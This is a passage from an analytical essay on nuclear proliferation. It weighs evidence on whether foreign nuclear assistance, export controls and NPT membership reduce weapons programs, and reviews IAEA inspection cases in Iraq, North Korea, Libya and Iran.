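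Romania was more successful. In 1978 a firm in France, which was already an NSG member, sold it shielded chambers for extracting plutonium. The firm offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985.

Export rules later became much stricter. As Miller recounts, the United States made full-scope safeguards a condition of its nuclear exports in 1978, but the NSG did so only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret program. NSG members also agreed to control more "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. So for the first decade and a half of Hymans's slowdown, a buyer could get a reactor from most suppliers while keeping other facilities closed to inspectors.

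### Does sensitive help lead to the bomb?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested the effect of foreign help using data for every country from 1945 to 2000. He counted only what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He did not count ordinary reactors or training. The table lists his twelve recipients, with first-weapon dates taken from the start of this account.

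| Recipient | First sensitive help | Supplier | First weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | 1966 or 1969 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | 1987 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | West Germany | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | None |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | None |
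| Algeria | 1986 | China | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | 2006 |

After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, Kroenig found that states that received foreign nuclear help were about eight times as likely as other states to acquire the bomb in any given year (an increase of 711 percent). Among states that already had a weapons program, help made this a little over four times as likely (an increase of 338 percent). The smaller figure is more informative because suppliers may help states that want the bomb anyway, and comparing only states with weapons programs partly accounts for this. Kroenig also matched recipients with the most similar non-recipients and found an even larger effect.

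These percentages rest on very few cases. Nine states acquired the bomb in the period he studied, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result holds if any one of the three is left out, but most states that received such help never acquired the bomb.

Some of the coding is also debatable. India is coded as having received no sensitive help, despite the American contribution to its reprocessing plant, and counting it as a recipient would strengthen the result. The article describes Egypt as a state that failed because nobody would help it, but the list includes French help with reprocessing from 1980.

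The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that foreign assistance helps so much. He argued in 2005, in work Kroenig cites, that recipients still struggle if they lack tacit knowledge. His 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, argued that assistance can even impede a nuclear program.

Hymans's dates give this view some support. The four recipients of sensitive help that got the bomb took about 18 years on average, while the six states that succeeded without it took just under six. Half of the eight recipients succeeded, compared with six of the nine other states. But this comparison cannot show that help slowed anyone down, because strong programs needed it less. North Korea had been trying for 17 years when Pakistan's help began, and Libya for 27. It seems more likely that help improves a weak state's chances without making it as fast as a strong one.

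The kind of help probably matters too, because some help passes on tacit knowledge as well as equipment. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig notes that when China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

### Civilian help and nuclear power

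Sensitive help is rare, and suppliers can refuse it without giving up the ordinary nuclear trade. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that civilian cooperation also spreads the bomb, which would mean that the bargain in Article IV of the NPT works against the treaty's main purpose. Fuhrmann found that states with more civilian cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them, even when the help consisted of training scientists or supplying research or power reactors. He concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". Civilian help gives a state knowledge and equipment that make a later weapons program look cheaper.

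The IAEA also provides civilian nuclear help. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, a 2014 article by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the agency's technical aid from 1972 to 2000 and found that states with more projects related to nuclear fuel and reactors were more likely to have weapons programs. As the number of such projects rose from the average of 0.7 to 4.1, a typical state's predicted chance of having a weapons program in a given year rose from 0.14 percent to a still very small 0.75 percent.

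Aid may lead to weapons programs, but a government that has already decided to build a bomb also has good reason to ask for help with uranium. Brown and Kaplow found higher levels of aid up to three years before programs began, which suggests that the aid sometimes came first. But governments may plan a program for years before researchers can date its start. The agency had stopped giving aid for enrichment and reprocessing in 1977, so most of the aid they measured was for more modest work, such as uranium exploration. A former inspector told them that the uranium in Pakistan's weapons came from sources developed with the agency's aid.

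Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) challenges this research most directly. Twenty-eight states that were building or running power reactors never pursued the bomb. Only five states had an energy program before their weapons program, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began seeking weapons. States with a reactor running or under construction started weapons programs in 0.51 percent of years, compared with 0.20 percent for other states, but most of the gap disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. Energy programs also made little difference to whether states that sought the bomb acquired it. Four of the nine that had an energy program at the time succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none.

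Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also make it politically harder, because they attract attention and leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers. To test whether they attract attention, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of states that were seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 15 percent of the assessments if the state had a nuclear energy program, and in 52 percent if it did not. But they also overestimated far more often when there was an energy program (48 percent against 15 percent), so their assessments were correct only slightly more often. Reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure, and states with energy programs faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they sought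 the bomb, compared with 9 percent for the others.

Dependence on suppliers is easier to show. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of the twelve belonged to the NSG. Sweden had hoped to make plutonium for weapons in its civilian reactors. But the reactors used American heavy water, and the cheaper design Sweden was considering by 1963 would have needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. This was one of the reasons Sweden did not build a bomb, despite its technical ability.

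Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because Fuhrmann studied nuclear agreements and Miller studied energy programs. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. A government that signs an agreement and gets some training gains knowledge without depending on anyone for fuel. Miller's sample is small, though, and includes few weapons programs, so he cannot rule out a moderate effect. After allowing for wealth and industry, his best estimate is that an energy program raises the odds that a country pursues nuclear weapons by 40 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

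### When suppliers cooperate

Every supplier gains by selling nuclear technology, and each fears that a competitor will make the sale if it refuses. Gheorghe argues that only the great powers can overcome this incentive to sell, and only when they get on well enough to police the market together. She expects controls to be weakest when the great powers are bitter rivals and strongest when there is only one great power. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were mostly hostile, and two did between 1975 and 1990, when relations were better. In the period of American dominance that followed, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave up its own.

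The slowdown after 1974 depends heavily on when India is counted as acquiring the bomb. Gheorghe uses its 1974 test, while Way and Weeks use 1988. With the later date, six states acquired the bomb in the first 30 years and three in the next 16, which is about one every five years in both periods, so very little of the slowdown remains. This does not prove that the NSG failed, because India had already bought what it needed before the group existed.

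North Korea also fits Gheorghe's argument less well than she suggests. She holds that it could get sensitive technology only from Pakistan, a supplier outside the cartel. But Miller reports that, according to IAEA analysis, North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by 1992. Kroenig dates Pakistan's help from 1997, five years later.

A cartel that limits competition for customers also does little to stop a government that wants its friend to have the bomb. Some of the most important help was more strategic than commercial. The Soviet Union "loaned" China the main parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, partly because it feared an American attack on China. Kroenig finds that states are more likely to give sensitive help to a country that shares an enemy with them, and less likely to give it if they are much stronger than the recipient or vulnerable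 to superpower pressure. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), which covers more than 2,000 agreements, suggests that strategy drives civilian sales as well.

In 2019, Gheorghe predicted from her theory that proliferation would rise sharply as rivalry among the United States, Russia and China weakened the NSG. China was already selling nuclear technology to Pakistan, despite the group's rule against supplying states outside the NPT, and members could not agree on whether to admit India or Pakistan. The Quincy Institute also describes cooperation among the three powers as faltering. No state has acquired the bomb in the seven years since 2019, but most of the later programs took much longer than that.

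### The Khan network

Most countries that seek the bomb get help from other states, firms and illicit networks, as Carnegie (2010) pointed out. The best-known network was A. Q. Khan's. According to Kroenig, Pakistan, with Khan's help, supplied sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Pakistani officials said that Khan and other individuals had acted on their own, but Gheorghe notes that experts are skeptical because the government had itself shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

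The network exposed a basic weakness of the controls. Pakistan had acquired enrichment technology despite them and then became a supplier that had never agreed to the rules. After that, NSG members could no longer cut off supply by refusing to sell.

Even so, Khan's customers had mixed results. Libya gave up its program, and North Korea tested a bomb, though probably using its own plutonium. Iran got much further with its centrifuges than Libya did. In 2007 American intelligence thought Iran might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009, but Iran still has none.

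### Separating controls from difficulty

Export controls probably made bomb programs slower and more expensive. After South Korea lost the French plant, its scientists experimented with enrichment in a laboratory, where they could not produce enough material for a bomb. Romania could not expand its small plutonium operation into a full plant without foreign help, which by the 1990s it could not get. Iraq tried at least four other enrichment methods before settling on the old American one from Oak Ridge. It would have had no reason to do this if it could have ordered a working plant.

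How much delay export controls added depends on how hard it is for a state to build the plant it was refused. If Kemp is right that almost any state can make simple centrifuges, a refusal delays the project by a few years, but it may end the project if Hymans is right about how badly many states manage such work. Kroenig's own results suggest that a country's industry matters more than foreign help. States that made steel and had substantial electricity generating capacity had about thirty times the risk of acquiring the bomb that other states had, while receiving sensitive help multiplied the risk by eight.

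Suppliers tightened export controls just as bomb projects came increasingly from less capable states, so timing cannot be used to separate the effect of the controls from that of technical difficulty. Separating them would require comparing states of similar ability and ambition, some of which found a supplier and some of which did not. Kroenig's matched comparison comes closest to this, but only three of its recipients of foreign help had acquired the bomb.

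## Whether joining the treaty changes what states do

Few members of the NPT have tried to build a bomb. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states that ran a nuclear weapons program at some time between 1968 and 2010, excluding the five the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Nine of them belonged to the treaty for at least part of their program, and only North Korea among those nine went on to test a bomb. Skeptics and defenders of the treaty can both accept roughly these numbers, but they disagree about whether the great majority of members held back because of the treaty or would have held back anyway.

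### The screening objection and the reply

The political scientist Richard Betts called the treaty an effect of nonproliferation, not a cause of it. On this view, which CSIS summarizes, membership reflects what states already intended and doesn't constrain them. A state with no nuclear ambitions gives up very little by joining and becomes entitled to civilian nuclear cooperation, while most governments that do want a bomb stay out. High compliance is then weak evidence that the treaty restrains its members. Skeptics add that a state that thinks its survival is at stake can ignore the treaty, because the NPT leaves enforcement to other governments.

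The same difficulty affects research on treaties in general. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) studied a commitment that International Monetary Fund members make about their currency policies. She argued that researchers cannot measure a commitment's effect without accounting for everything that led states to make it.

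Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method. The first point matters for the NPT because, although most of its members would probably never have built a bomb, the treaty could still have constrained the minority that might have.

Defenders of the treaty think that inspections deterred some of that minority, and that membership can constrain a state in other ways. It may strengthen domestic groups that would lose from a violation, such as the operators of nuclear power plants. The same state can also be screened when it joins and constrained later, because a treaty can outlast the government that joined it. A leader with nuclear ambitions may take office years after a predecessor ratified the NPT in good faith, and find that expelling the inspectors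 would reveal the plan to every country able to stop it.

### An invented example

Suppose that 20 out of 100 states are interested in a bomb and 80 are not. Of the uninterested states, 78 join a treaty against nuclear weapons, while only five of the interested states join. Among the interested states, 40 percent of members and 40 percent of non-members pursue a bomb. The uninterested states never do, so the treaty has no effect.

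| | Members | Programs among members | Non-members | Programs among non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 uninterested states | 78 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 interested states | 5 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| All 100 states | 83 | 2 (2.4%) | 17 | 6 (35%) |

In this example, there would be eight programs with or without the treaty. Among states interested in the bomb, 40 percent of members and 40 percent of non-members pursue it. The bottom row combines interested and uninterested states, and there the rates are 2.4 percent for members and 35 percent for non-members. A researcher who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than nine-tenths. Researchers cannot directly compare interested members with interested non-members, because governments do not announce that they are interested.

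If the treaty instead reduces the rate among interested members from 40 percent to 10 percent, the expected number of programs falls from eight to 6.5. The treaty has removed three-quarters of the risk for every interested state that joined, but it has prevented less than a fifth of all programs, because most interested states stayed outside. A treaty's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore depends on how many interested states it attracts as well as on how strongly it binds them. The real NPT did badly at attracting them in its early years and much better later, when holdouts such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined, although those three had already ended their programs by then.

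### Thirteen studies and a closer comparison

Most statistical work on the causes of proliferation includes NPT membership as one factor among many. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed this research in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces their tally of 13 studies. Six found less proliferation under the treaty, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

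We can learn little from this tally. Much of the research draws on the same two lists of weapons programs, so the 13 studies are far from independent. Proliferation is so rare that a study can easily miss a real effect, which weakens the seven mixed or negative results. The six favorable results may not reflect a real effect, because a treaty that only screened states, without changing what they do, would also produce a negative correlation between membership and proliferation, as in the invented example.

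Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. Their data covered 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They first estimated each state's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties. They then used this willingness and other characteristics to estimate its chance of ratifying the NPT. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, these characteristics included its relations with the superpowers, nuclear cooperation agreements and GDP.

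Fuhrmann and Lupu next matched country-years by the estimated chance that the state was a treaty member. For example, a state outside the treaty with a 70 percent estimated chance of membership would be matched with a member whose estimated chance was also about 70 percent. A state that was almost certain to join may have no close match outside the treaty, so this kind of comparison gives it little or no weight. They then ran a regression on the matched sample to see whether the members in it pursued nuclear weapons less often.

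States outside the treaty were an estimated 6.65 percent likely to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 percent estimated for states inside it. The difference is statistically significant.

A state with a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing a bomb each year has about an 87 percent chance of doing so at some point in 30 years, since its chance of going 30 years without pursuing one is 0.9335^30, or about 13 percent. The same calculation gives about 29 percent for a treaty member. Both results assume that the yearly chance stays constant and that each year is a new opportunity to begin. If the yearly figures partly reflect programs that were already running, the 30-year chances are too high.

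Both figures describe the matched sample, not a typical state. Members in that sample have to resemble states that stayed out of the treaty, and many of the states with nuclear ambitions stayed out. Countries that would never have considered a bomb therefore count for much less in the sample than in the world as a whole. Across all members, a 29 percent chance would mean 29 programs for every hundred states over three decades, but Kaplow counts only nine members with programs in more than four decades. The other figure would mean that nearly nine in ten states outside the treaty sought a bomb, which did not happen. The ratio between the two figures is more useful than either, but it too is an estimate for states whose membership was in some doubt.

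In an earlier version of their study, quoted by Rethink Priorities, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that ratifying the NPT had about three times as large an effect on whether states pursued nuclear weapons as an enduring rivalry did, and about seven times as large as an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union. The second figure may understate the influence of alliances. If a superpower made an ally ratify the NPT and the ally then gave up its plans, the analysis may attribute the alliance's effect to the treaty.

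### What the matching may have missed

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If members and non-members also differed in some way that affected their nuclear plans but was missing from the model, the estimate will be wrong, a problem called omitted variable bias. The obvious example is the desire for a bomb, which governments have good reason to hide.

Suppose that researchers studying the invented example find a fairly good sign of nuclear interest. It picks out 40 of the 100 states, made up of all 20 interested states and 20 uninterested states that all joined the treaty. Among them, two of the 25 members have programs (8 percent), compared with six of the 15 non-members (40 percent). The treaty has no effect, but it still appears to cut the risk fivefold, which is close to the effect Fuhrmann and Lupu found for the NPT.

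But the hidden difference in this example is very large, since every non-member wants a bomb and only a fifth of the members do. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. A skeptic can still believe that the desire for a bomb is a factor that large, because it is an unusually powerful reason to seek one. With a smaller hidden difference, the treaty would still have a real effect, but a weaker one than the published figures suggest.

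The comparison could instead understate the treaty's effect. The United States and the Soviet Union worked hard to get their client states into the treaty, and several countries in the American sphere were considering nuclear weapons at the time. If the superpowers pushed hardest where they were most worried, some members were more interested in nuclear weapons than the non-members they were paired with.

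Better measures of states' interest in nuclear weapons might help. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used machine learning to predict proliferation risk from trade records and other data. Governments can hide their intentions more easily than they can hide all of their imports. However, the most informative item in the trade data was explosives for signaling, ahead of nuclear reactors and their parts, so it is unclear whether the model found signs of weapons work. The study was also designed to predict risk, not to measure the effect of the NPT.

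Hymans's list also has only nine programs that began between 1970 and 2000, the years Fuhrmann and Lupu studied. Three of them, in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Iran, began when the country was already a party to the treaty. Singh and Way do not count Yugoslavia as having pursued a bomb, and leaving it out reduces the three to two. A statistical model may contain thousands of country-years, but these few programs supply most of the information about what leads a state to start one. Rethink Priorities makes a similar criticism. It regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's study as probably the best available, but the evidence as a whole as somewhat weak.

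Because there are so few cases, the findings are more sensitive to disagreements over dates, like the one about South Korea, and over which programs to count. Kaplow added Libya and Syria to Jo and Gartzke's list, which raised his count of members with weapons programs from seven to nine.

NPT members also differed in whether they were inspected. The treaty requires members to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but Kaplow reports in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that the average delay was nearly ten years. In 1995, only 55 percent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. Many of the others presumably had little nuclear material to inspect. Even so, a variable that records only whether a state has ratified the NPT groups countries that had regular inspections with countries that had none. If inspections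 are what constrains states, this probably makes the treaty look less effective than it was in the countries that were inspected.

### A question that statistics may not settle

Bressler, who wrote the CSIS essay on the statistics, considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's analysis the most credible statistical answer so far, though he suspects that the underlying question may have no statistical answer. Short of rerunning history without the NPT, the best experiment would assign membership at random, but governments chose whether to join, for reasons closely connected with their nuclear plans.

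In Bressler's account, a government with no interest in nuclear weapons joins gladly. A government that wants a bomb may join reluctantly, under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming an outcast, and then find that inspections and the threat of punishment make a program too risky. In other cases, a new government regrets its predecessor's decision to join. All of these states appear in the data as members without a weapons program. Asking governments about their motives doesn't reliably distinguish these cases, because a government with nuclear ambitions has every reason to deny them, and even a sincere government may fail to convince others.

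The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question". Different explanations fit the same data equally well, so more data of the same kind would not show which is right. Better dates for nuclear programs would make the estimates more precise but would not show why a state joined the treaty.

Bressler leaves open the possibility of finding an instrumental variable, something that pushed certain states into the treaty but did not otherwise affect whether they sought a bomb. If those states then started fewer weapons programs, the treaty would be the likely reason. It is hard to think of such a variable. Pressure from a superpower brought some states into the NPT, but a superpower that can make a state ratify can also protect or punish it, so its influence does not work through the treaty alone.

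Bressler's argument gives better reason to doubt the estimated size of the treaty's effect than to doubt that there was one. Researchers may never be able to say how many programs the treaty prevented. But if it had no effect, some hidden difference must explain all of the nearly sixfold gap that remained after Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for the differences they could measure. That is possible, but the finding should make it seem less likely. In the essay on the treaty's general record, Bressler also concludes that the treaty probably did some good, partly because inspections revealed information that other governments acted on. He favors detailed studies of individual countries, where documents may show what leaders wanted before and after they joined. Such studies still have to establish when a secret program began and ended.

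### What a treaty can do by screening

Even a treaty that changed no member's plans could affect the spread of nuclear weapons, because other governments could learn something useful from who joined. They can learn more from a group of related agreements than from a single treaty, which only divides states into members and non-members. A state may join the NPT but delay its safeguards agreement for years, and it may accept or refuse the stricter inspections that the IAEA introduced in 1997. In his paper on selective enforcement, Kaplow used these choices to estimate how strongly each state supported nonproliferation.

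Kaplow then looked at which states seeking nuclear weapons were sanctioned or had their nuclear facilities attacked. Those whose memberships indicated stronger support were less likely to be targets. His explanation is that other governments expect such a state to respond to milder pressure, and would fear its bomb less if the pressure failed.

This makes screening more useful than the skeptics allow, because it helps other governments decide where to direct their efforts. It also weakens one argument for the treaty. If membership constrains states by increasing the penalty for cheating, a state that is deeply involved in the regime should be treated more harshly when it breaks its promise. Kaplow's result suggests that such a state is often treated more leniently. Membership may still raise the expected penalty by making cheating more likely to be detected.

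Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, want to judge the treaty partly by whether it exposes violations. For them, detection includes monitoring, verification and screening, which is a continuing assessment of the risk each state poses. Their evidence is a study of North Korea, not a statistical comparison. They rightly point out that if the only measure of success is that no programs exist, a program that inspectors uncover counts as a failure. But detection limits the number of nuclear states only if fear of exposure deters governments or if other countries act on what the inspectors find. Exposing violations is a reasonable standard for an inspection agency, but it doesn't measure how many bombs the treaty prevented.

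### Confidence that others will comply

Many governments may have wanted a bomb only if their neighbors got one, and such governments do not fit the skeptics' usual division into those that want a bomb and those that do not. When the UN Secretary-General asked states in 1962 on what conditions they would give up the right to nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said they would do so if their neighbors did the same. A treaty could matter a great deal to these states without forcing them to do anything they did not want to do.

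In *Compliance* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow bases his theory on this kind of conditional promise, arguing that each member keeps its promise only as long as enough others keep theirs. Governments differ in how much cheating they will tolerate. A country with no serious enemies may not care how many others cheat, while one in a dangerous region may want almost perfect compliance.

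Governments cannot observe each other's secret programs, so they have to estimate how many other members will cheat. At first they judge by the treaty's design, especially how strict its inspections are, and later they can also judge by its track record. Suppose a government is willing to abstain as long as it expects no more than two other members to cheat. It expects one to cheat, so it complies. If inspectors then expose three secret programs, it may start one of its own, which gives other governments more reason to worry. Years without a new violation can make governments more confident that others will comply, and so more willing to comply themselves, which raises confidence further. But a clean record is reassuring only if inspectors would probably have detected a violation.

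The treaty's history fits this account fairly well. In the early 1970s, many governments doubted that the NPT would last, and several members were pursuing nuclear weapons or working towards the ability to build them. Japan had secret commissions study its nuclear options into the early 1970s, and its officials warned the United States that further tests by India or other countries might lead it to seek a bomb. It ratified the treaty in 1976. The early 1990s brought several successes, including South Africa's accession and the end of the Argentine and Brazilian programs, and no country started a new weapons program in that decade. A Japanese defense study of 1994–95 rejected nuclear weapons and listed damage to the nonproliferation regime among the drawbacks.

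Other explanations fit the same events. The Cold War ended just as the successes began, which may have reduced the demand for nuclear weapons and encouraged states to join the treaty. Japan also had an American security guarantee, and by Kaplow's own account it ratified the NPT after deciding that keeping that protection was in its interest.

Kaplow tested the theory statistically on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognized nuclear powers. He measured the treaty's track record as the change in the number of members seeking nuclear weapons over the previous three years. After he controlled for wealth, conflict, rivals, alliances and type of government, each increase of one in this measure was associated with nearly double the odds that a given member was pursuing a bomb. The association appeared only in periods when at least about a quarter of members had accepted full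 inspections. The theory predicts this, because a good or bad record means little if nobody is checking.

Part of this result may be automatic. Unless Kaplow left each state out of its own count, a state that starts a program raises the current number of violators and so worsens the track record that is supposed to explain its decision. A shock that affected many countries at once, such as a decline in confidence in American protection, could also lead several governments to start programs within a few years without reacting to one another. And the share of members under inspection changed along with much else in world politics, so those other changes may explain part of the pattern.

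If Kaplow is right, however, comparing members with non-members misses some of the treaty's effect, because the treaty can also reassure governments outside it that their neighbors are not building bombs. He suggests that doubts about whether the NPT would restrain others may have influenced Argentina and Brazil, neither of which was a member when it began its program in the 1970s. Fuhrmann and Lupu's method measures only the difference between the two groups, so it leaves out any reduction in risk that both share.

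The theory also implies that the treaty's success could reverse. In February 2026, Semafor's *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* reported that Poland's president had called for Poland to pursue its own nuclear capabilities. Poland is a member in good standing, but its president cited the danger from Russia, which the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, rather than cheating by other members. Iran's departure would test Kaplow's argument more directly, because its neighbors would have to decide whether to keep a promise that Iran had given up.

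## Inspections and norms in individual countries

Case histories, unlike statistics, can show what happened after an NPT member began to cheat. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all did secret nuclear work while they belonged to the treaty, and other governments eventually found out in each case. North Korea was the only one of the four where the IAEA's own inspectors made the decisive discovery, and the only one that went on to build a bomb.

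### From declaration to response

Inspection restrains a state through a series of steps. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then account for the material by counting items, taking samples and comparing the operator's records with their own measurements, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the months between visits. If something doesn't match, or if outside information suggests the declaration is incomplete, the IAEA asks for an explanation and wider access. Its 35-state Board of Governors can then find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council, or governments acting on their own, decides how to respond.

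A weakness at any step reduces deterrence. If a government thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being caught in a violation, and a 50 percent chance of facing serious consequences if caught, it expects only a 25 percent chance of facing those consequences.

| State | Declaration | How the secret came out | Referral | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Left out its enrichment program | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | July 1991 | The Council had already ordered disarmament |
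| North Korea | Nearly five years late, then incomplete | IAEA samples in 1992 | April 1993 | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, but no UN sanctions until 2006 |
| Libya | Left out its enrichment work | Western intelligence and Libya's own admission in 2003 | March 2004, for information | Libya had already agreed to disarm |
| Iran | Left out experiments and imported uranium | An exile group in 2002, then IAEA inspections | February 2006 | UN sanctions from December 2006, then a deal in 2015 |

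### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site, and the government was building a large enrichment plant farther north, at Tarmiya.

Inspectors could account for the material Iraq had declared, but they had no routine right to look anywhere else. The safeguards agreement allowed "special inspections" of other places, but the agency did not ask for one in Iraq. It had no satellites or spies of its own to help it decide where to look, and Western intelligence services had missed much of the program too.

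Iraq's secret nuclear program was exposed because the country lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programs and gave inspectors far wider powers than the NPT does. Iraq still tried to hide its equipment, and in June its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of the enrichment machinery. In September another team seized documents that described work on bomb design.

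In 1990, Iraq tried to make one weapon quickly from French and Russian fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors would have noticed at their next visit that the fuel was missing, but a government that needs only a few months to build a bomb may not mind being caught afterwards. Accounting for fuel can warn other states, but they have to act before the bomb is finished.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

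After Iraq, the IAEA tried to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In the early 1990s its board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites and use information from governments, including intelligence. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories that can identify tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are very hard to clean up.

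Other changes needed a new legal agreement. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, requires a state to report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts or researching enrichment. The state must also declare its uranium mines, its trade in specialised nuclear equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. Under these rules, they could have visited the workshops at Tuwaitha.

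Under the protocol, inspectors still need a reason, and often a tip from an intelligence service, to visit a place the state has not declared. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have it in force, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined to adopt it, and Syria had not accepted it when it built the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

If the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, stricter inspections should have made it more effective. Only one project on Hymans's list, Syria's, began after 1997, which is consistent with this. But few states outside the treaty were left to start one. The protocol also raises the screening problem again, because governments with nothing to hide are the most willing to accept it.

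### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, when it wanted power reactors from the Soviet Union. Its safeguards agreement was due to be in force within 18 months but did not take effect until April 1992. By then it had a working reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

In its first declaration, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim chemically because one form of plutonium decays steadily into americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores, where inspectors might have been able to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

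In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, but the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that the 1993 notice still counted and that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

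A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods that held enough plutonium for several bombs. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and reprocessed the rods the following year. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

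Inspectors did well here, detecting the violation only months after inspections began. The response was much weaker. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear program until 2006, and nobody used force. Still, the seals and cameras helped keep that plutonium out of weapons for eight years, a substantial delay for a government that had already shown it wanted to break the rules.

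### Libya and Iran

Libya had been under safeguards since 1980, but inspectors did not detect its attempts to enrich uranium. British and American intelligence services found out about them because they had penetrated the Khan network, which was supplying the centrifuges. Libya offered in March 2003 to talk to the two services about its weapons. In October, Italian authorities searched a ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up the program.

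Inspectors then verified what Libya had and oversaw its removal. The board reported Libya to the Security Council but praised its cooperation. The inspections did little to expose the program, but they made Libya's promise to give it up much easier to believe. They mattered less than they would have for a stronger program, because Libya's had achieved so little in three decades.

In August 2002 an exile opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water facility at Arak. Some plutonium-producing reactors need heavy water. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz in February 2003 and later found particles of highly enriched uranium, many of which came from secondhand Pakistani equipment. By November the agency had established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Iran had secretly enriched uranium and separated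 small amounts of plutonium, and had not declared uranium it imported from China in 1991.

Iran's violations concerned the undeclared uranium and the experiments. Building Natanz was not clearly illegal, because the rules Iran then followed required a state to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA had closed this gap for most members during the 1990s by asking them to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the change only in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007.

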